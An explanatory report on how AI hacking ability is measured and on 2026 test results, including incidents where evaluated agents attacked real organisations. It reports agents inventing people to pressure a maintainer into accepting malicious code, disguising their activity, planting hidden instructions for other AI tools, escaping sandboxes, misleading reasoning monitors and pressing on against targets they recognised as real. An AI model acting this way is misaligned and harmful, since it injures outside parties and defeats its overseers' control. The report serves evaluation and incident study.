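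Some testers also report whether a model solved a task **at least once**, which sounds much more impressive. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds on 40% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on CyScenarioBench and succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios.

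**Success within a budget** counts only the attempts that finish before a given limit. In the invented example, it is 20% at 15 million tokens and 40% at 20 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends reporting the whole curve, because a score still rising at the limit is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Irregular proposed measuring **cost per success**, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. The five attempts used 80 million tokens and produced two successes, so each success cost $40. With a limit of 15 million tokens per attempt, they would have used 67 million tokens and produced one success, for $67. With a limit of 40 million, attempts 2 and 4 might have run on without finishing, which would raise the cost per success to $60. In real tests, AISI and Irregular also found that the cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again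 as more of the money is spent on attempts that won't succeed.

The measure also depends heavily on prices. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token range run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 but $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, a cheap model that succeeded once in 100 runs would cost $119 per success, while an expensive one that succeeded half the time would cost $170. An attacker might still prefer the expensive model, since 99 failed break-ins give defenders many chances to detect the attack.

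### The time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes at a set reliability. Most testers follow a method from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* sets it out in four steps: estimate how long each task takes an expert, run the model on all the tasks, fit a curve to its success at different lengths, and read off the length at which the curve crosses the chosen reliability. A common form of the curve is

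$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time $t$, $h_{50}$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h_{50}$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of 30 minutes. Its horizon is therefore two hours or half an hour, depending on the reliability chosen.

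This makes headline figures easy to misread. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that put the horizon of two leading models at roughly three hours at 50% reliability. AISI normally uses 80% reliability. On the curve above with $\beta$ equal to 1, that would reduce three hours to 45 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble AISI's puzzles. The model itself may take more or less time.

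The human times are uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Cybench uses the time the first team took to solve each puzzle in competition, which ranged from two minutes to 25 hours. Most experts would presumably be slower than those teams, so a horizon based on these times would probably be too short.

Estimates of long time horizons are also based on few tasks. In May 2026, only six of AISI's tasks took an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. The best models solved nearly all of them, so AISI could not tell how quickly their success rate would fall on longer tasks.

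The measured horizon also depends on the token budget. AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the leading models' horizon from roughly two hours to 14. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is longer than any task in the test, so the figure depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The larger budget also made the past year's progress look about 60% faster, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A claim that AI hacking ability doubles every so many months therefore means little unless the token budget is given.

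### Choices that raise or lower a score

As in CAISI's tests, switching **safeguards** off overstates the danger from ordinary customers, but leaving them on understates what the model could do without them. The score without safeguards is the better guide to open models, because users can often remove the safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's puzzles, and AISI got past the refusals by trying again. In its summer 2026 tests, AISI switched off developers' filters and allowed internet access to reflect what a capable human attacker could do.

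Testing a model with a small **token budget** understates how dangerous it is, especially on long tasks. The models AISI tested solved about 8% of its puzzles only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and none finished The Last Ones on less than 30 million. Across AISI's puzzles and METR's programming tasks, a task that takes a human twice as long required roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A large budget would overstate the danger if attackers could not afford it, but AISI's puzzle runs with a 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average.

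Simple **scaffolds** also lead testers to understate how dangerous a model is. The UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised success on a programming test by almost 40% compared with a minimal scaffold. Attackers have a strong incentive to build good scaffolds, and the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign built one.

With few attempts, chance can push a score up or down. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The right number of attempts also depends on the attack. A criminal who can try hundreds of companies needs to breach only one, so testing a single attempt per task understates the danger. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds overstates the danger to a particular company that would notice the first failure and respond.

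A test without active defenders overstates how dangerous a model is, perhaps by a lot. In The Last Ones, nobody watches for intruders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. GPT-6 Astra's results on Irregular's short tasks suggest how much this could matter. It averaged 100% on simulated network attacks but 52% on evasion. AISI plans ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response. Switching off built-in protections also overstates the danger. Astra exploited a browser flaw in a FrontierCyber challenge that had the browser's own sandbox disabled, and Irregular acknowledges that a complete attack on an ordinary browser would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

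The effect of a model **recognising a test** is harder to predict. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox and tried to hide who was running it. The agent still identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of a human operator. A model that knows it is being tested could deliberately do badly, or "sandbag", and its score would then understate the danger. By December 2025 AISI had found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but had seen no evidence of them doing it spontaneously. A model may also attack more freely because it believes the target is simulated. The test would then overstate its willingness to attack real systems, though not its ability.

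## What the published cyber tests have found

In early 2024 the best AI models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, and before April 2025 none could complete AISI's expert-level puzzles. In December 2026 AISI reported that two models had broken into a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted weakness. The table lists the main results published from April 2026 onwards, oldest first.

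| Model | Tester and test | Result | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | AISI, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 runs completed | Planted weaknesses, no defenders |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI, The Last Ones | 2 of 10 runs | Same range |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | AISI, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 runs | Planted weaknesses, no defenders |
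| GPT-5.6 Sol | Irregular, FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 challenges | Real software, nothing planted |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular, FrontierCyber | 86 of 226 challenges | Same challenges |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI, Zero Energy | No run completed | Safeguards off, automated protection only |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs | Same range |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 runs | Same range |

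### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones. It averaged 22 steps over ten runs, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, and its results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. On expert puzzles it succeeded 73% of the time, with five attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but AISI could not tell how it would do against a well-defended one.

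AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards. The model completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs, according to gentic.news, and scored 71.4% on the expert puzzles against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. AISI had first published a higher score for Mythos Preview, 73%, and the difference may be because it changed the set of puzzles or ran them again. GPT-5.5's lead is smaller than the gap between the two Mythos Preview scores, so it means very little. Its improvement on GPT-5.4, which scored 52.4%, is much clearer.

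Ten runs are also too few to rank the two models on The Last Ones. One common way to show the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which gives the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ runs:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95% interval, $z$ is 1.96. Three successes in ten give a centre of about 36% and a margin of 25 points, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. Two in ten give about 6% to 51%. The intervals mostly overlap, so GPT-5.5 could easily be the better model.

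AISI would need about 290 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 30% from one of 20%. At AISI's estimate of $85 a run for Opus 4.6, that would cost roughly $25,000 per model. A government could afford this, but would probably learn more by spending the money on a harder range.

AISI concluded from GPT-5.5's results that the recent gains in hacking ability are not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the general public, but within weeks a competitor had a model of about the same ability. Anthropic's caution therefore gave defenders less time than they might have hoped.

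AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower, the industrial range which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten. The interval for The Last Ones is about 31% to 83%, which still overlaps with the first version's. One genuine completion of Cooling Tower, however, is enough to prove that a model can do it. The same article gives GPT-5.5 three completions of The Last Ones instead of two. AISI may have run it again, or one of the accounts may be wrong, but the extra success doesn't change the comparison.

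### How fast the models have improved

AISI also estimates how quickly models' time horizon grows. Its estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, it grows over a year by a factor of

$$2^{12/d}$$

A doubling time of 8 months means growth of about 2.8 times a year, and 4.7 months means about 5.9 times. Suppose a model can handle tasks that take an expert one hour. After two years at the slower rate, its successors could handle tasks that take eight hours, about one working day. At the faster rate, they could handle tasks that take 34 hours, most of a working week. The difference matters to a defender planning two years ahead, but the data are not good enough to be sure of either rate.

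Later models did better than both estimates implied. AISI found that recent models had exceeded its previous trends, and counted the improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest it had seen since it began testing. These two models could be the start of a faster trend, or a single jump after which progress returns to its old pace.

The time horizon is becoming a poor measure of progress because the best models have solved nearly all of AISI's longest puzzles. Newer evidence from cyber ranges and real software shows that models kept improving, but it can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

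### Open models and the time defenders have

Developers cannot monitor or recall open-weight models after release, so AISI measures how many months these models trail closed ones. This gap is a rough guide to how long defenders have before attackers can get the same abilities without safeguards.

In summer 2026, open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. The best open model AISI had tested was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. On the puzzles, it matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the puzzles and did worse than GLM-5.2 on the range.

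AISI is less confident in the range results because it has only a few ranges and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. It has since shrunk, but the difference in ability may not have. If closed models' time horizons double every 8 months, a lag of six to ten months leaves open models behind by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.4. If they double every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months leaves open models behind by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.8. This calculation is rough because AISI didn't measure the lag with time horizons, but it suggests that the lag in months can shrink even if open models only match the faster improvement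 of closed models.

The lag in months matters more to defenders. Suppose a bank uses a new closed model on its release day to find a flaw in a common program, and reports it with the usual 90-day disclosure deadline. If the maintainer takes all 90 days and an equally capable open model appears four months after the closed one, users have about one month to install the fix before anyone can find the same flaw with a downloaded model. If the lag is seven months, they have about four.

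If the lag holds, an open model as good as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026, and one as good as GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, would appear between January and April 2027. These dates are rough and may be too early, because AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps of April.

CAISI has published one relevant result with AISI, a July 2026 preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights its developer planned to publish at the end of that month. According to AISI's summary, Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models in hacking ability. This fits AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag, because Kimi K3 was released only three months after Mythos Preview, and it is not evidence that the lag is growing. The agreement between the institutes adds some credibility to the finding,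 because the American government has a commercial and political interest in finding Chinese models inferior, which the British government shares to a much smaller degree.

Attackers are already using AI, including open models. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. An organisation that still has those weaknesses has no time left to prepare, however far open models lag behind closed ones.

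### GPT-6 Astra on real software

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI and compared it with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The first four rows of the table give the share of FrontierCyber challenges that each model solved, and the other rows give average success rates.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
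| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, long operations | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks, evading detection | 51% | 52% |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. The Wilson intervals for their success rates are about 11% to 20% for Sol and 32% to 45% for Astra. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this wide, so the sample is large enough to rank the two models, at least on challenges of this kind.

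Astra also found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. One affected a widely used open-source database, including its newest release at the time. Astra wrote an exploit that let an attacker who could reach the server over the network run commands on it. Another affected an up-to-date phone, where an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them. Irregular is reporting all the flaws to the makers and has left out the technical details. These discoveries are in some ways better evidence than the scores, because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported.

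Astra was much better than its predecessor at finding flaws and carrying out long operations, but hardly any better at avoiding detection. Companies that watch their networks closely may therefore face a smaller increase in risk than those that rely on keeping intruders out. How much smaller is unclear, because a short evasion task is very different from evading a real security team.

Irregular judged overall that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI's next range tested something close to an attack on a fully hardened target.

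### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security firm SpecterOps. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate groups of Windows accounts and machines, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run endpoint protection software, which looks for malicious activity.

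The models started on a machine connected to the network, but without a username or password for the company's systems. Their one objective was to obtain the scrambled form of the password for the research network's main administrator account, and AISI gave them no advice on how to get it.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With only 12 runs, the Wilson interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate extends down to about 76%, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

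*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) takes its headline figure from a run that lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so the newer model did the same work for about 60% less money. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

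The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges, perhaps partly because a model could follow a planted route there without doing original research. However, the older GPT-5.6 Sol also needed to do original research on Zero Energy, and it did not get through.

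The setup error makes the result harder to interpret. AISI meant the models to compromise some outward-facing machines before moving inside, but a misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as internal ones and reach the protected services directly. They could therefore skip a stage of the attack that might have stopped some runs. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same shortcut and still failed, so the error alone did not guarantee success. Real companies misconfigure routers too, but AISI would have to repeat the test with the router fixed to measure how the models do against the network it designed.

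Several other conditions made the attack easier than it might be at a well-run company:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- No person or AI system was responding to alerts.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials, because it did not work well inside the simulation.
- The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

Some conditions made the test harder for the models. The network had no employees for a model to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies have. A better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guide could also have improved the models' results. Most organisations use cloud services to manage their accounts. Zero Energy lacks these services, and it is hard to guess whether adding them would help the attacker or the defender.

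AISI has so far reported results on this range only for OpenAI models, though it expects to test other developers' models. The results therefore do not show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic or Google. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same day, the NCSC told organisations that the progress of advanced models changes how they should weigh their risks.

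### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework offers two ways for a model to reach the Critical level for hacking. As OpenAI sets them out, the model must meet at least one of these conditions:

- It can find zero-days of every severity and develop working exploits for them in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

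OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, one level above the High rating it had given GPT-5.6 Sol. It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched that model in November. Constantin reports that AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the rating for both Astra models.

The Zero Energy results support the second condition much better than the first. The models were given only an objective, worked without help and devised new techniques. But Zero Energy is one simulated network, and the condition refers to more than one hardened target. The results provide little evidence about whether models can find zero-days in many critical systems. Irregular's tests on real products are better evidence on that question. Astra found serious flaws in some of those products but solved no Elite challenge.

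Astra's safeguards keep most customers from using its full hacking ability. When OpenAI tested attempts to jailbreak the model for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who fails can rephrase the request and try again until the developer bans the account.

### Where the testers agree and disagree

OpenAI, Irregular and AISI all tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and their findings are consistent. The model did not complete an attack in OpenAI's browser tests, solved about one in seven of Irregular's real-software challenges and failed on Zero Energy.

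Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6, but by very different amounts. Anthropic's count of working exploits was about 90 times as high, while AISI's average number of completed steps was only 38% higher. Both results can be right because an exploit works only if every part of it works. A moderate gain in skill can therefore turn many near misses into successes, while an average of completed steps rises more gradually. AISI's own count of full completions, which rose from none to three in ten, looks more like Anthropic's result. When a company's figures differ from a government's, the gap may reflect the kind of score each used rather than exaggeration by either.

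The real disagreement concerns GPT-6 Astra.

| Tester | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100% on ExploitBench, 39% on the version with newer flaws, 42.4% on ExploitGym | Critical |
| Irregular | 86 of 226 challenges on real software, none of them Elite | Meaningful risk, but no success against fully hardened targets |
| AISI | 11 of 11 finished runs on Zero Energy | Supports the Critical rating |

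The ExploitGym figure, which noze reports, comes from a harder test of exploit-writing than the original ExploitBench. A model that fails more than half of such tasks would not obviously deserve the highest rating on that result alone. Yet OpenAI's assessment was more alarming than that of the private firm it had worked with. That counts against the suspicion that developers always play down their models' dangers, although a reputation for powerful models can also help developers sell them.

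Much of the disagreement is probably about the word "hardened". Irregular reserved "fully hardened" for targets that Astra never beat. AISI called Zero Energy hardened even though it had turned off one of Windows' protections and nobody was watching the alerts. OpenAI's definition of Critical does not specify how many protections a target needs. If "hardened" is read strictly, Irregular's result is a reason to doubt the Critical rating, but the models qualify for it under AISI's usage. The disagreement would narrow considerably if someone reran the Astra models on Zero Energy with the router repaired, the Windows protection turned back on and a security team responding.

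## When tests reached real systems

AISI invented the company Zero Energy and built its network, so a model that breaks into it harms nobody. But between January and July 2026, models taking hacking tests for AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked real organisations without any of the testers intending it.

### AISI's incident

In late July, AISI was using one hacking challenge to compare a new cyber range with an older one. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models made 122 attempts in total, including 43 by Mythos 5 and 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the models internet access so they could download tools.

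In 10 of the 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The 21% may overstate how often Mythos 5 would do this on its own, because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

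In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI coding tools to find. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

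On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had found the malicious code, ended every run and isolated the machines. But the activity had started on 25 July, and the alert came from general monitoring of AISI's systems. An agent that had not used Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

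AISI alerted GitHub, which hosts the open-source project. Together they removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the model had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties and published its account in early August. iTnews reports that AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour.

No agent escaped its sandbox, as AISI stresses, but the sandbox was meant to protect AISI's other systems and did not protect anyone outside AISI.

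Outsiders disagreed about how much credit AISI deserved. The law firm Pinsent Masons wrote that the institute had moved quickly, and noted that its 35-page technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including AISI's own decisions. The firm also reported suspicions that the incidents at AISI and the developers were a stunt to show off powerful new tools. That suspicion fits AISI poorly, since it sells no models and its report mostly embarrassed the institute itself. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all, and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. He could make that criticism because AISI had published the conditions. Its openness is to its credit, but doesn't show that its original judgement was sound. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, the non-profit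 evaluator, though the two were still settling the scope when the report came out.

### The developers' own tests

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a zero-day to break out of an isolated test environment and reach the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models also compromised accounts at four other online services, according to TechSpot. OpenAI had noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, stopped its cyber tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Another unreleased model had compromised some of OpenAI's internal infrastructure. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

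The disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached real organisations. This rate, about one in 23,500, is not comparable with AISI's much higher rate because most of Anthropic's tests had no working internet connection. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, in a batch of transcripts that its first search had missed.

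In all four incidents, the model was solving a capture-the-flag puzzle in an environment that Irregular had built. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

| Model | What it reached | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Third parties' systems | Attacked after it had been unable to abort the task |
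| Opus 4.7 | A company that shared its name with the fictional target | Recognised the company as real and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software package, and through one of them a security firm's database | Kept stating that the internet was simulated |
| Internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

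According to the July report, the Opus 4.7 case did the most damage. The model obtained credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows. Anthropic added in a later assessment that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic started its review on 23 July, identified the first three incidents the next day and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and the fourth incident dated from January. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then examined. Anthropic found nothing else as serious.

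### Why the models attacked

In July, Anthropic thought its models had honestly mistaken real companies for part of the exercise because they had been told they had no internet access. The company described this as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developer intends.

By September Anthropic had withdrawn much of that explanation, and it regretted inferring what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. It now identified the faults as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

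The strongest evidence comes from replays, in which researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run at chosen points and changed what the model saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the history of the run, were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly when it was not partway through a task that depended on believing the system was not real.

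Replays also cast doubt on July's most encouraging finding, that the internal research model had stopped its attack without prompting. In most replays it continued, so the original stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, attacking much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

On 23 October AISI published its own study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In replays, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked the model separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. These results are hard to explain if the model was simply mistaken about where it was.

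Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Agents in AISI's test hid evidence and coordinated with other agents. Anthropic had found no attempt to do either in the incidents in its own tests, which it described more mildly.

AISI's task may have worsened the problem, because in a number of runs a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it, so the prompt cannot be the whole cause.

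In a simulated puzzle with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test. By contrast, AISI reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

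### The false police tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* that on 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. In a separate incident, a model submitted forms to another government website, which Anthropic did not name, instead of stopping before submission.

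The police site's spam filter caught the tip before any detective saw it, according to the Associated Press' *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", though the delay was 81 days, which is closer to three months.

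The direct harm was small, but the case shows that the problem extends beyond hacking tests and stronger models. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's weaker models. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, so better containment of hacking tests alone would not have prevented the tip.

### What the arrangements had in common

The models reached the internet in three ways. AISI gave them access on purpose, Anthropic and Irregular left it open by mistake, and OpenAI's models broke through a barrier. Checking the connection before each test would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents but not OpenAI's, because OpenAI's barrier was in place but had a flaw that nobody knew about.

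AISI and Anthropic had both switched off safeguards. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A test without safeguards needs much stronger containment than an ordinary product, because the sandbox must also prevent what the safeguards would have blocked. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

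**Monitoring** came too late in every case. AISI took up to three days to notice, and Anthropic took months. Some of Anthropic's newer monitors would still have missed the worst incident. They read a model's written reasoning, and were misled by Mythos 5's reasoning that the internet was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

The testers also had no agreed party to notify. AISI went to GitHub, and Anthropic went to the affected companies and to the public registry where Mythos 5 had published its package. Each decided for itself whom to tell and how fast. A legal deadline that started at discovery would have made little difference to Anthropic's January incident, which went undiscovered for about seven months. A common contact point would still help, because an attacker who hit one victim may have left traces at another. Britain has begun to plan for such incidents. According to Muncaster's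 *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026), the measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, include new incident response for AI threats.

### New security, and its cost in realism

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. With support from the NCSC, it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. AISI now expects its staff to justify internet access each time. It had also promised to check that a model can solve each task by the intended route.

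The pause was in effect on 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so AISI's most demanding tests were unavailable when they would have been especially useful.

Anthropic tightened its tests in stages. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets online, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also set requirements for outside partners that run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it paused some training and reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their old work. On 9 October it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

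Testing a model without internet access is less realistic, because human hackers download tools, read about newly published flaws and rent servers. Testers can supply the tools from a local copy, but the model may still score lower than it would if a criminal were using it. So far, the restriction does not seem to have hidden any important abilities. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy after introducing the new controls, and the model still completed every run.

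The loss is probably greater for tests of how a model behaves. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not shown that Mythos 5 was capable of such conduct, and the company learned of it only because a test accidentally reached real systems. When Anthropic simulated that test, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A sealed test therefore cannot easily show what a model would do to a target it has identified as real. Deliberately giving a model a real target would be indefensible, so testers will have to build more convincing simulations and rely more on records of ordinary use.

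### Who is liable

The Record observed that the incidents raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. If the malicious code in AISI's test had got through, its victims could have blamed AISI for running the agent or Anthropic for supplying a version without filters. Anyone harmed by Anthropic's own tests could also have blamed Irregular for the environment. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that is not an acceptance of legal liability.

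A court may soon have to consider part of the question. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Hacking laws are generally written for cases where a person meant to break in, but here the people involved had meant to keep the agents out. The US Federal Trade Commission has also demanded documents on safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

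### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's breaches, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only asked both companies for more information about the breaches, including whether they affected organisations in the EU, and is assessing their replies.

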